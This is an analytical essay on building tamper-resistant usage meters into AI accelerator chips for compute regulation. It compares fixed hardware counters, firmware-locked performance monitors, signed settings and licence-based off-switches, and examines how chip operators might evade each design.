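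Confidential computing makes it harder to reuse existing monitors. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* includes counters among the debugging features that are unavailable inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory even the operating system can't read. The H100 has the same restriction, so NVIDIA would have to build a mode that keeps a few coarse counts running without revealing the customer's work. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) questions whether the security assumptions behind these environments are acceptable for AI governance at all.

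The firmware route also makes the regulator dependent on NVIDIA, since the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A US agency could probably tolerate that, particularly if it could inspect the code. In an agreement between the United States and China, the Chinese government would have to accept usage figures from software that only an American company can change.

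## The case for dedicated fixed counters

The argument for separate circuits starts from the fact that NVIDIA designed its performance monitors to let operators reconfigure them. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that users must not be able to control a secure meter's value, and that nobody should be able to reset it except in circumstances agreed beforehand, such as a licence renewal. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), commercial GPUs have no trustworthy or tamper-evident way of monitoring usage.

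A fixed counter is the most direct way to build a secure meter because it removes the settings an operator could change. However, software can stop and overwrite most of the fixed counters that ordinary processors have had for years.

### What the meter would count

O'Gara and colleagues list five quantities worth metering: the volume of data moved to and from memory, the volume sent off the chip, the number of arithmetic operations, the total number of instructions, and the use of the tensor cores.

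Only the arithmetic count can be compared directly with a FLOP threshold. Off-chip transfers matter for rules that limit how fast chips in a cluster may exchange data, since frontier training depends on fast links between chips. Memory traffic helps an inspector judge what kind of work the chip was doing.

The five also overlap, which makes a false count easier to spot. If someone with physical access cut the wire that feeds the arithmetic counter, the chip would report almost no arithmetic while its tensor cores were busy and its memory traffic was heavy. Tampering with a meter's wires is hard to prevent outright, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a proposal for licensing chips through their firmware, treats this kind of check as a partial defence. Under that proposal, the owner has to lose something when a check fails, such as the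 rest of the current licence. Under a reporting rule, an inspector could simply open the server after a mismatch.

### From an execution unit to a running total

O'Gara and colleagues set requirements but don't specify a circuit. In a simple version, an execution unit raises a one-bit signal in the cycle when it completes an operation, and a wire carries that signal straight to the meter, without a selector. The meter counts completions rather than issues, so an instruction that the chip has to issue twice because its data wasn't ready still counts once.

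A FLOP meter must then weight each completed operation, because one operation can perform many FLOP. A tensor-core operation that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 FLOP. A multiply-add instruction that works on 32 pairs of numbers at once performs 64 FLOP, or fewer if the program has switched off some of the 32 lanes. A small circuit therefore has to calculate how much to add from the type of instruction and the number of active lanes. This makes a FLOP meter more complicated than a counter of busy cycles, and a future number format could make the meter's built-in weights wrong.

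The weights go to a register in each SM. The register's only input is its own previous value plus the new weight. Neither the driver nor the firmware can load a different value, because no wire runs from the chip's command logic to that input. The designer also has to keep the register off the GPU's ordinary reset line, because drivers routinely restart the GPU after a crash, which would otherwise reset the count to zero.

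O'Gara and colleagues would allow a reset when a licence is renewed, but a designer could avoid that exception by having the renewal raise the chip's limit instead. The register would then never need to go down.

The meter then has to add up the counts from all the SMs, and the total can overflow a 64-bit register, which holds values up to about 1.8 × 10^19. An ordinary processor core completing three billion instructions a second would take almost 200 years to fill the register, but a GPU performing 10^15 FLOP per second would fill it in just over five hours, after which the count restarts from zero. At 40 percent of peak speed, the count would restart 56 times in a month, so a regulator who read the register once a month would learn almost nothing about the chip's total usage.

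Counting in larger units fixes this. Suppose the chip has 100 SMs, each performing 10^13 FLOP per second. Each SM keeps a small 30-bit register and sends a pulse to a central 64-bit register whenever the small one overflows, which happens every 2^30 (about a billion) FLOP. An SM sends roughly 9,300 pulses a second and the whole chip fewer than a million, so the central adder has well over a thousand clock cycles to process each one. The central register takes more than 600,000 years to overflow. When the power goes off, the meter loses at most the partial counts in the 100 small registers, about 10^11 FLOP, which the chip performs in a tenth of a millisecond.

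This circuit removes four of the five control points because it has no selector, no start or stop command, no way to write the stored value and no sampling schedule. The fifth, the reading path, remains because the total still has to leave the chip. If the designer taps every unit that can multiply matrices, including the integer units, a program also can't avoid being counted by changing number formats.

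### Keeping the total when the power goes off

The central register is made of ordinary on-chip memory and loses its value when the power goes off. O'Gara and colleagues call for a monotonic counter, one that can only increase, that keeps its value while the chip is off. Flash memory is their likely candidate for storing the count, but it is slow to write, and a typical cell wears out after somewhere between a thousand and a hundred thousand rewrites, depending on its type.

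So the chip can't save every change, and the designer has to choose how often to save. The table shows the consequences of each choice for a chip that runs for five years. The figures for lost work assume the worst case, in which a chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second loses power just before the next save. The last column compares that loss with a licence for 10^21 FLOP.

| Time between saves | Writes in five years | Most work lost in one power cut | Share of the licence |
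|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 158 million | 10^15 FLOP | 0.0001% |
| One minute | 2.6 million | 6 × 10^16 FLOP | 0.006% |
| One hour | 43,800 | 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.36% |
| One day | 1,825 | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 8.6% |

Hourly saves seem infrequent enough for the memory to withstand, particularly if the chip spreads its writes over several cells. An accidental power cut would leave a third of a percent of one licence uncounted. But an operator could hide all of its work by cutting the power 59 minutes after each start, so that the chip never reached a save and always restarted with the same old total. The operator would lose only a few minutes an hour, because training jobs regularly store their progress to recover from crashes.

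O'Gara and colleagues propose a capacitor that holds enough charge to run the circuit briefly after the power fails. The chip saves its total hourly, and if it detects that the power is failing, it uses the stored charge to write the current total to flash. An attacker could target the capacitor, so it would have to sit inside whatever protects the rest of the meter.

They also mention rounding the total up each time the chip starts. With hourly saves, the chip would add an hour of full-speed work to the total at every start, so cutting the power before a save would not hide any work. This would slightly overcount honest owners' usage. Fifty restarts in a year would add 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP to the total of a chip that really performed 1.3 × 10^22, or about 1.4 percent. The total would be an upper limit, which seems good enough for rules that already tolerate errors of 30 percent.

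Existing security hardware offers limited help. *CRISP* (2024), which presents a design that stops attackers from replacing stored data with an older copy, reviews the available monotonic counters. Those in Intel's SGX, a system for protected programs, were impractical because of limits on speed and usage. Those in Trusted Platform Modules, security chips found in most PCs, are also slow and wear out quickly. Few applications have needed a permanent counter that updates constantly for years.

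### A meter that is also a switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoids the storage problem by counting down. Each security block in the design starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a single-use random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a national regulator or a group of governments. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key the manufacturer has built into the wiring, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation subtracts one. The logic that stops working when the allowance reaches zero could be an adder or a switch that routes data around the chip.

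Petrie chose a design that stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. This also makes resets harmless to the regulator. An attacker benefits from resetting a meter that counts up, but a chip with Petrie's blocks doesn't work when the allowance is zero, so cutting the power only throws away licensed computation. As a defence, a block that detects someone disturbing its supply voltage can set its own allowance to zero.

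As a meter, though, the design leaves most of the record-keeping to the authoriser. The blocks keep no lifetime total, so the record of a chip's use is the list of licences issued to it. That list gives only an upper limit, because the owner may not have used them all. The blocks also don't all count FLOP. One that controls a data switch would count packets, and someone would have to work out how many packets a given amount of training produces. Petrie suggests that later versions could sign a log of the computations they allowed, which would come closer to a usage record.

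The attack that threatens a simple counter also threatens the blocks. Petrie's list of attacks includes a program written to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls, and the proposed defence is to audit the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks cover every path. An attacker would gain more by skipping a path in this scheme than in a reporting scheme, because it would give them unlimited use of the chip.

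### Three processors with fixed counters

The processors in ordinary computers and servers show how much protection a fixed event gives by itself. Applications run with the least privilege, the operating system with more, a hypervisor (which runs virtual machines) usually with more still, and the firmware that starts the machine with the most. A counter's trustworthiness depends on which of these kinds of software can pause it or change its value.

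Intel's processors have three counters that always count the same events, which are completed instructions, the core's active clock cycles, and active cycles at a constant reference rate. But software can turn each counter on or off through a control register and can write any value into it. According to Intel's guide for programs that share the monitor, the write instruction works only at the operating system's privilege level. An ordinary application therefore can't falsify the count, but anyone who controls the operating system can.

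RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions that any company may use in its chips. The *RISC-V Instruction Set Manual, Volume II*, from RISC-V International (2026), requires a 64-bit counter of completed instructions. Software in machine mode, the highest privilege level, can write any value to the counter and can stop it by setting one bit in another register. The stop bit lets software save energy by stopping unused counters, or stop all the counters at once to read their values as of the same instant. Software at lower levels can only read a copy of the counter. After a reset the counter may hold any value, so it can't serve as a lifetime total.

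Optional extensions to the standard loosen this further. RISC-V International's *Counter Delegation Extensions* lets machine mode allow the operating system to write to and stop selected counters, because switching to machine mode and back slows profiling down. *Cycle and Instret Privilege Mode Filtering* makes the instruction counter skip work done at chosen privilege levels, which keeps one program from learning about another. These features are useful for profiling but would be loopholes in a meter.

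Arm comes closest to a secure meter. *Activity Monitors Unit (AMU) extension in AArch64 Linux* (Voinescu, 2019) describes Arm's activity monitors as counters for system management. They include four fixed 64-bit counters, which track core cycles, ticks of a constant-speed clock, completed instructions, and cycles lost waiting for memory. Only software at the chip's highest privilege level can write to these counters, according to *Activity Monitors Event Counter Registers 0* (Arm, 2026), or pause them, according to Arm's specification of the register that switches them off. On a chip with a separate firmware level, neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can do either.

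| Counter | Who can pause it | Who can change its value |
|---|---|---|
| Intel fixed counters | Operating system | Operating system |
| RISC-V instruction counter | Machine mode, or the operating system if machine mode allows it | Machine mode, or the operating system if machine mode allows it |
| Arm activity monitors | Highest privilege level, usually firmware | Highest privilege level, usually firmware |

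Arm's counters still depend heavily on firmware. Voinescu notes that firmware has to switch them on, and save and restore them when a core powers down. They reset to zero on a cold start, and may always read zero if the firmware is faulty. Trusted Firmware-A's *Activity Monitors* (2021) describes how Arm's reference firmware also saves and restores two of the four counters, those for completed instructions and memory waits, whenever the processor switches between normal and secure mode. This keeps software in normal mode from learning about secure work, but it also means that the counts this software reads leave that work out.

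An Arm counter can count correctly and still give a shifted reading. Under certain settings, an application or operating system that reads the register gets the true count minus an offset, which lets a hypervisor give each virtual machine its own starting point.

A GPU meter built to Intel's rules would not protect against tampering by an operator, who controls the operating system. One built to Arm's rules would, as long as the GPU ran only firmware signed by NVIDIA. But the regulator would then have to trust that firmware, just as it would if the firmware read the existing monitor and refused the driver's attempts to reconfigure it. A dedicated counter adds protection only if even the vendor's firmware can't pause it or write to it. None of the three processors restricts its firmware this way, but their designers had no reason to distrust it.

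### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold a product, Intel On Demand, whose customers do have a reason to want a lower reading. It lets the owner of a server processor activate features after buying the chip. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), the owner writes a licence into permanent memory on the processor, the On Demand hardware checks it against a certificate stored earlier, and the feature becomes fully active after a cold restart.

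Since late 2022, the Linux interface has also offered a meter certificate, a read-only file with usage figures for the activated features. A Linux tool by Box decodes the certificate into a processor identifier, a unit of time in milliseconds, and one counter for each feature. The figures come from the On Demand hardware through a mailbox, a small channel for passing requests and answers.

Intel's scheme is a good precedent for a vendor building per-chip usage meters into ordinary server hardware, but a weaker one for resisting a hostile owner. The kernel documentation describes hardware checks on the licence but mentions no cryptographic signature on the usage figures. If the figures are unsigned, an owner could run an altered driver that reports false ones. The meters also count milliseconds, which suits billing better than compute thresholds, because a feature that is active for an hour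 may do a little work or a lot. And a company that cheats Intel risks a dispute with its supplier, whereas a developer hiding a training run may be concealing something worth billions of dollars.

### Objections to new circuits

A mistake in a circuit lasts for the life of the chip. In an essay on hardware controls for AI chips, Rohlf (2024) acknowledges that a pure hardware design would be harder to defeat than firmware, but expects it to cost more per chip and be harder to update.

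How much this matters depends on the mistake. If the meter adds 64 FLOP for an operation that performs 128, the regulator may be able to correct the figure afterwards, provided the chip keeps a separate total for each kind of execution unit. It would be more serious if some unusual instruction went uncounted because it didn't raise the completion signal. Every chip of that generation would have the flaw, and a developer could exploit it across a whole data center by changing its software. Fixed counters are supposed to prevent this kind of easy, scalable cheating. To guard against mistakes in the security blocks, Petrie proposes keeping them small enough to audit, proving their logic correct mathematically, and putting several independently designed types on each chip.

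Being patchable gives firmware less of an advantage than it seems to. Rohlf also warns that patching these controls would be harder than patching ordinary software, because an adversary would have the chips. An operator who benefits from a flaw has no reason to install the update that fixes it. A licensing scheme could require the new firmware before renewing a license, but a scheme that only collects reports has less leverage.

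A second weakness is that a fixed counter doesn't protect the count while it is being read. The shifted readings on Arm processors show how a correct count can change on its way to the reader, and O'Gara and colleagues list the secure transmission of a meter's output among the problems that still need research. They suggest that a secure meter and a small cryptographic module that signs its readings might be enough, without the larger protected environment that confidential computing requires. The fixed wiring protects the number until it leaves the meter, and the signature protects it afterward. A regulator would need both, and would have to pay for new silicon to get the fixed wiring.

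The objection that carries the most political weight is that hardware controls invite abuse. NVIDIA has publicly opposed building kill switches and back doors into chips, arguing that hackers and hostile actors would exploit them. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a back door so that government agencies could listen to phone calls. Worries about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues also argue that an agency able to watch or control large numbers of AI chips would itself become a target for attackers, and that leaks about a competitor's work, or even the fear of leaks, could speed up a race between developers.

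Supporters of metering reply that a counter only measures. It receives signals from the circuits that do the work but can't send any back, so nobody could turn off a chip by hacking its counter. It also exposes much less than the Clipper chip would have, because a total of operations contains no customer data or model weights. The total takes up eight bytes, while Petrie's blocks would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip. Petrie concedes that operators of data centers cut off from the internet may worry that other data could leave the same way.

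I find this reply — as far as it goes — correct for reporting rules.

The case is weaker for licensing, because a licence needs something that acts on the count. Once a chip has a trustworthy total, a designer only has to add a comparison with a limit and a way to slow the chip down, which makes the counter part of a control mechanism. Petrie's design builds the counter and the control mechanism as one circuit from the start.

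Counters can also leak information. Voinescu explains that Linux stops applications and virtual machines from reading Arm's activity monitors partly because even four simple counters might expose what other code on the machine is doing. That risk comes mostly from frequent readings, so a meter could release one total a day or month, which would still be enough to check usage against a compute threshold. O'Gara and colleagues recommend disclosing information only with the owner's knowledge and consent, and publishing the mechanism's design. Publication would matter a great deal to foreign buyers, who can't tell from a counter's readings whether the chip also contains an off switch.

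## Locking the settings of existing monitors

If software sets a counter to track the tensor cores and nothing can change that setting afterward, the counter goes up in exactly the same cycles as one wired permanently to them. Supporters of reuse conclude that a chip maker can lock the monitor it already has instead of adding new counters. Whether they are right depends on the locking method. There are at least five, and they differ a lot in whom they prevent from changing the setting.

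### A driver that refuses requests

The weakest lock is a rule in the driver. When a program tries to change a selector that the meter is using, the driver returns an error and leaves the selector unchanged.

NVIDIA's driver already locks some settings. Profilers can ask it to turn on or off clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. According to comments in NVIDIA's published driver code, the driver holds the requested setting until the profiler releases it, and returns a "state in use" error to any profiler that asks for a conflicting setting. Other commands can still change some power settings, according to the same comments, so the lock blocks only one way of changing them.

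A driver rule blocks ordinary users from all five control points. NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* explains that the driver already denies these users access to the counters by default. An operator who compiles an altered driver can still reach all five control points, and the rule stops a cloud tenant only if the provider's driver is running.

Even an honest operator needs some kind of lock, because tools that share a monitor can spoil each other's readings by accident. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* for version 3.3, another profiler can change the settings of the counters for NVLink traffic between GPUs after DCGM has started monitoring. DCGM cannot prevent this and may then return errors or invalid values.

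### Firmware that owns the selectors

A stronger design enforces the rule in the chip. The hardware ignores any write to the selector registers unless it comes from signed firmware, which picks the events, runs the sampling windows and adds up the totals. The firmware rejects the driver's requests for changes, and the operator can't edit the firmware.

NVIDIA's chips already have most of the parts needed to lock these settings. Small processors called Falcons handle security, start-up and power management. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three privilege levels for Falcon code, as of the Ampere generation of 2020. Heavy-secure code can reach almost everything on the chip, while light-secure and non-secure code is less trusted. A program fixed in read-only memory at manufacture verifies the signature on heavy-secure code before it runs. The heavy-secure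 code then verifies and loads the firmware that runs day to day, which on Ampere is light-secure.

The hardware also enforces these levels. Only heavy-secure code, not light-secure firmware or the host computer's processor, can set up a certain protected region of the GPU's memory. Separate mask registers control whether the host processor can access particular other registers. Putting the selectors behind such a mask looks like a modest extension of what NVIDIA already does, though outsiders can't tell whether current chips could do it without a hardware change.

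If the firmware is sound, locking the settings prevents the operator from changing which event is counted, when counting starts and stops, the stored value, or the sampling schedule. If the firmware also signs each total before the driver handles it, the operator cannot alter the total during readout without detection.

NVIDIA could still change the count, and so could anyone able to obtain its signature. The operator could still install an older, correctly signed firmware release from before the rule existed. NVIDIA lists such rollback attacks among the threats that its confidential computing mode is meant to stop. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a broader remedy, a hardened security module on each data-center chip that blocks the chip from working unless its firmware is valid and up to date.

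The main objection from abroad is still that the meter depends on one American company, NVIDIA. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that updates to a governance mechanism could require several countries' agreement, with chips rejecting any update that lacks it. That would stop NVIDIA from quietly changing the meter after a treaty took effect. A foreign government still wouldn't know whether the firmware reported usage accurately when the treaty began, so somebody would have to inspect that first version.

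### A lock bit set at boot

If firmware can change the selectors, an attacker might be able to make it do so. A lock bit prevents even the firmware from changing them. When the chip starts, a small signed program writes the selector settings and then sets the lock bit. The hardware then ignores every write to those settings, from any source, until the next reset.

The RISC-V standard has this kind of lock, but for memory-protection rules instead of counters. Once software sets the lock bit on a rule, even software at the highest privilege level cannot change that rule until the processor core resets. NVIDIA's nearest equivalents work on a larger scale. The slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* describe the confidential mode of the H100's generation as immutable while the GPU is running. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*,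 a start-up program sets aside a write-protected memory region for power-management data, and only heavy-secure code can access that region afterward.

The lock has to cover the register that sets the length of the sampling window and the control that turns the counters on and off, as well as the selectors, because an operator could use either one to lower the count. The destination of the readings also needs locking. ShadowScope+, a research monitor by Almusaddar and colleagues, can send its samples either to the GPU's main memory or to a checking circuit on the chip. A meter would have to be locked to something like the on-chip route.

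Locking the selectors can't protect the running total, which something outside the monitor has to keep. If firmware keeps it, the total is only as trustworthy as the firmware.

The lock also opens at every reset, and an operator can reset a GPU at any time. The signed program must therefore reach the registers before any other code does, which the chain of signature checks at start-up is designed to ensure. Hardware debugging routes are a separate risk. A server usually has a baseboard management controller, a small second computer for remote maintenance, which can read a GPU's performance counters without involving the main operating system. Chips also have a debugging port, JTAG. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the port and limits the maintenance route to basic health data. A locked meter would need these restrictions all the time.

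A chip maker could go further and burn a fuse in the factory, which would keep the lock in place through every reset. The selector could then never change, so a mistake in its setting would be as permanent as a mistake in the wiring.

### Signing the settings along with the count

Another approach allows the settings to change but records them. Each report from the chip contains the total and the settings that produced it: the event on each selector, whether the counters were running, and the length of the measurement window. The chip signs the whole report. If a regulator finds that a count came from double-precision instructions instead of the tensor cores, it rejects the reading.

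A snapshot isn't enough, though. If the chip reports once an hour, an operator could switch the selector to a quiet event one minute after each report and switch it back one minute before the next. Every signed copy would show the correct setting, but the work done in the 58 minutes between switches would go uncounted.

The chip therefore also needs a change counter, a register that goes up by one whenever anything writes to the settings and that software can't lower. The operator's trick would add two to it every hour. Reports also need sequence numbers, so that nobody can resubmit last month's report. NVIDIA solves a similar problem on the encrypted link between the GPU and its host, where both ends count the messages. A recorded message sent again fails the check because the receiver's count has since increased.

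NVIDIA's confidential computing already provides coarse signed evidence of a chip's settings. The host can request proof of which firmware a GPU is running and whether its configuration is correct. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU started in DevTools mode, which restores the counters for profiling, is clearly identified as such and fails attestation. Because the mode can't change while the GPU is running, one signed statement covers the whole period since the last start, and no change counter is needed. This is a good reason to combine signed settings with a lock.

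Signed settings do not strictly close any control point, because the operator can still spoil the count, but they prevent the operator from doing so unnoticed. They rely on trustworthy firmware or circuitry to copy the settings from the real registers. If firmware does the copying, the design requires the same trust as one in which firmware controls the selectors, but it lets developers keep using the monitor.

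Evidence may be enough for a reporting rule or an inspected treaty. Licensing has to work without waiting for an inspector, so the chip could count any uncovered time as if it had run at full speed, much as a meter can round up after a restart. If the chip ran at 40 percent of peak during that time, the count would be two and a half times its actual use. That would annoy an honest developer, but it would remove any gain from cheating.

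### Profilers and meters need the same counters

In all the designs so far, the meter uses counters that developers also want for tuning training runs, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A meter that runs permanently leaves developers with fewer counters, and if a profiler takes those counters back, the usage record has a gap.

The conflict is already routine in data centers, where operators pause DCGM's metrics so that a programmer can run Nsight Compute. According to *Profiling*, NVIDIA's guide to those metrics, the pause leaves them blank for every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors. On a server with eight GPUs, a developer who profiles one of them for two hours can leave 16 GPU-hours without these metrics, 14 of them on GPUs that nobody was profiling.

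Cloud and research operators have procedures for turning off monitoring that conflicts with profiling. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* (2025) states that on GPU types including the T4, A10 and L20, certain metrics need exclusive access to the profiling counters and only one process can collect them. Customers who want to profile have to turn those metrics off temporarily. According to the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Nsight GPU profiler not working due to DCGM conflict*, users can add an option to a job that requests Nsight, and the center then turns DCGM off on the machines running that job.

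That last arrangement is sensible for a supercomputer center but would be a serious weakness in a meter, because a user with no administrator rights can have the monitoring turned off by asking. If a regulator accepted gaps for profiling, an operator could claim to be profiling all month. But if the regulator accepted no gaps, a developer would lose its best tool for finding out why a training job was slow.

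### Counters reserved for the meter

The way out is to split the monitor. A few counters belong to the meter and never change, and the rest stay with developers.

Arm's processors have supported such a split for years. A hypervisor writes a number into a control register to divide the event counters into two ranges. Software at every privilege level can use the first range, but only the hypervisor and the firmware can use the second (Upton, *KVM*). The split is meant to hide the second range from the operating system. *target/arm/helper* (Brucker, 2023) describes a correction to QEMU, a program that emulates processors, under which an operating system that checks how many counters the chip has should get only the number in the first range. It has no register through which to access the rest.

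On a GPU, a lock bit or the firmware would control the boundary between the reserved counters and the rest, because the operator also runs the hypervisor. The reserved counters then get whatever protection that lock provides on the first four control points, and the firmware signs the totals as before. The split adds continuity, since profilers cannot take over the meter's counters.

The burden on developers seems bearable. Reserving two of eight counters would raise the number of runs needed to cover all the V100's events from 11 to 14, but hardly anyone collects every event. Developers could also have read-only access to the meter's counts, which would restore much of what they lost.

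It is less clear whether two counters are enough for the meter. DCGM's guide lists which metrics the hardware can collect together on the T4, an older data-center GPU. Tensor-core and single-precision activity are in the same group, but half-precision and double-precision activity are each in a separate group, so DCGM has to time-share them with the first two. A permanent meter on that chip would either leave some arithmetic units uncounted or rely on estimates.

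NVIDIA's newer chips come much closer. GPM, the part of NVML that reads continuously running counters, has been available since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It reports activity for tensor cores and for three precisions of ordinary arithmetic, calculated from a single pair of samples. Wassermann and colleagues observed no interference between GPM and either DCGM or the Nsight profilers. This suggests that the H100 already has counters set aside for monitoring, though NVIDIA hasn't published the circuit.

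GPM falls short of a meter because it reports only percentages, not raw counts, and turning a percentage into an amount of work requires the clock speed. In an example from Wassermann and colleagues, GPM shows the SMs busy for 30 percent of cycles while the clock averages about 1,634 MHz, which comes to 490 million busy cycles per second. Assuming the top speed of 2,000 MHz would give 600 million, which is 22 percent too high. The team read the clock speed from nvidia-smi, so an operator could falsify that number as well as the percentage. After corrections for clock speed and idle time, the SM utilization figures differed from Nsight Compute's by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 28 points before. The counters seem accurate, and a signed raw count would make the corrections unnecessary.

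Reserved counters might also conflict less with confidential computing. If firmware alone could read them and released only a daily total, NVIDIA would have less reason to switch them off along with the rest of the monitor.

### Which adversaries each design stops

Every row of the table after the first assumes that the chip's firmware signs every total and that the driver keeps ordinary users out, as the driver does today. In the first row, the driver handles everything. "Cloud tenant" means a tenant with a whole GPU and its own copy of the driver.

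| Design | Ordinary user | Cloud tenant | Operator | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver refuses requests | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Firmware owns the selectors | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if the firmware is sound and current | Can cheat with falsely signed firmware or by altering the chip |
| Lock bit set at boot | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if the lock covers every setting and the firmware adds up correctly | Can cheat with a falsely signed start-up program or by altering the chip |
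| Signed settings, no lock | Stopped, but profiling leaves gaps | Can spoil the count, leaves evidence | Can spoil the count, leaves evidence | Can cheat with falsely signed firmware or by altering the chip |
| Reserved counters under a lock bit | Stopped, and profiling leaves no gaps | Stopped | As for the lock bit, and profiling is no excuse for a gap | As for the lock bit |
| Fixed counters | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped without relying on a lock | Can cheat by altering the chip or planting a flaw in its design |

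The biggest difference is between the driver and the firmware. Every option below the first row stops, or at least exposes, an operator that works only through software, as long as the firmware and the lock are sound. The lower rows differ less from one another, mostly in how much an outsider has to take on trust.

Every option in the table is weak against physical attacks. NVIDIA's confidential mode is designed to stop basic ones, such as tapping the connection between the GPU and its host, but not sophisticated ones. The CNAS report says that commercial security features in general weren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. Where inspectors can reach the hardware, CNAS thinks seals and occasional inspections might be enough for a regulator.

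### Whether a lock is as good as a wire

A counter with a locked event selector is equivalent to one wired to a single event if the lock works and the program that set the selector picked the right event. No measurement could then tell the two counters apart.

A fixed counter has an advantage over a locked monitor because it is hardwired and has no settings to lock or restore. Chip makers sometimes ship access controls that don't work quite as specified, and Intel's *855829* documents one on an Arm core. Power saving gives a lock more chances to fail, because ordinary registers lose their contents when part of a chip powers down, and something has to rewrite and relock the selector settings at each wake-up. Engineers also have to spend time proving that the lock has no gaps.

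But hardwiring a counter fixes only which event it counts. If firmware adds up the sampling windows and signs the total, as in most of the designs above, hardwiring would stop a dishonest vendor's firmware from pointing a selector at the wrong event, but the firmware could just as easily halve the total before signing it. Hardwiring therefore removes a small risk for a regulator who already trusts NVIDIA's firmware to add and sign, but it isn't enough for one who doesn't.

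Arm's activity monitors combine the two approaches in one block. Besides the four fixed counters, the design allows up to 16 auxiliary ones, according to Voinescu, and each chip's maker decides what they count. Trusted Firmware-A leaves the auxiliary counters off by default as a security precaution, which is some evidence that engineers consider fixed events safer. But the fixed counters depend on the same firmware, so an outsider who distrusts it has little reason to trust either set.

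Hardwiring a counter to one event matters most when no firmware sits between the counter and the signature. In such a chip, the execution units add to a total that only hardware can change, and a small signing module reads it directly. Even there, an event selector that the chip maker permanently locked with a fuse would work nearly as well as hardwiring. The chip would still need the protected total and the direct path to the signing module, which today's monitors lack. Advocates of new silicon would have a stronger case if they asked for those two parts first and treated the hardwired event as a useful extra.

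## Choosing what to count, and changing it later

The permanence of a fixed counter matters because its designer must choose among several quantities that "operations performed" can mean, and on recent chips these can differ by a factor of two to nine.

### One day's work on an H100

Suppose the tensor cores of an H100 are busy for 51,840 seconds, or 60 percent of a day. To convert that time into FLOP, a regulator has to multiply it by the chip's speed, which depends on the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number). Training commonly uses 16-bit formats. An 8-bit format is less precise, but the tensor cores perform twice as many operations in the same time.

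NVIDIA's product page lists top speeds for the H100 of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. These figures are wrong for this calculation because they assume sparsity, a feature that lets the tensor cores skip half of the multiplications when a model has zeros in the right places. NVIDIA's (2022) architecture guide for the chip also gives the speeds without sparsity, which are half as high. The table uses these lower speeds and adds NVIDIA's figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

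| Chip | Number format | Trillion FLOP per second, without sparsity | FLOP in 51,840 busy seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 5.1 × 10^19 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17,500 | 9.1 × 10^20 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 1.8 × 10^21 |

A busy-cycle counter gives the same reading for both H100 rows, so it misses a twofold difference there and an almost ninefold difference on Rubin.

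Developers switch formats to save time. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning one of the programs that a language model runs while generating text, on a Hopper chip called the H20. Changing the program's arithmetic from 16-bit to 8-bit cut its running time from 359 to 223 microseconds, although the model's design still called for the same number of multiplications. If a licence ran out after a set number of busy cycles, a developer could make it last longer by switching formats, without tampering with the meter.

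### What counts as an operation

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers and sets no minimum precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 64-bit one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that there is no standard way to measure a model's training compute. The paper counts all operations, including those on integers, because training may not always rely on floating-point arithmetic.

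The processing-performance score in US export rules accounts for precision by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits, so a busy-cycle counter would measure its bit-weighted work well. The same counter would be a poor measure on Rubin, which scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits.

A counter could include or exclude the multiplications a chip skips because of sparsity. NVIDIA includes them in what it calls "effective" speed, but a literal count would leave them out. The choice probably matters little for training, since NVIDIA's training figures for Rubin don't assume sparsity.

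Padding is the opposite case, because the chip performs operations that nobody needs. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026), the H100's tensor-core instruction for a common 16-bit format always works on 64 rows of a matrix. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each request supplies one row of new data per step. With a single request, the other 63 rows hold zeros, and the chip multiplies them anyway. In one test, the profiler's reading implied that the chip was using 6.9 percent of its peak matrix speed, but useful work was only 0.11 percent. With one to eight requests at a time, the reading overstated the useful arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64.

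Under a literal definition, those multiplications by zero are operations, and a hardware count includes them, though an estimate based on the model's architecture does not. Padding should have little effect on training, which feeds the model long stretches of text at once. Siavashi and colleagues didn't test training, but when their models read long prompts in one go, the rows were full in all 182 cases.

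Generating text could still matter to a training threshold, because a recital of the AI Act suggests including the compute spent on synthetic data, which a model usually writes one token at a time. A developer producing such data in bulk doesn't need quick responses, so it can process 64 or more texts together and fill the rows of each instruction. With 32 texts, half of each instruction would be padding, and a hardware count would be double the useful compute.

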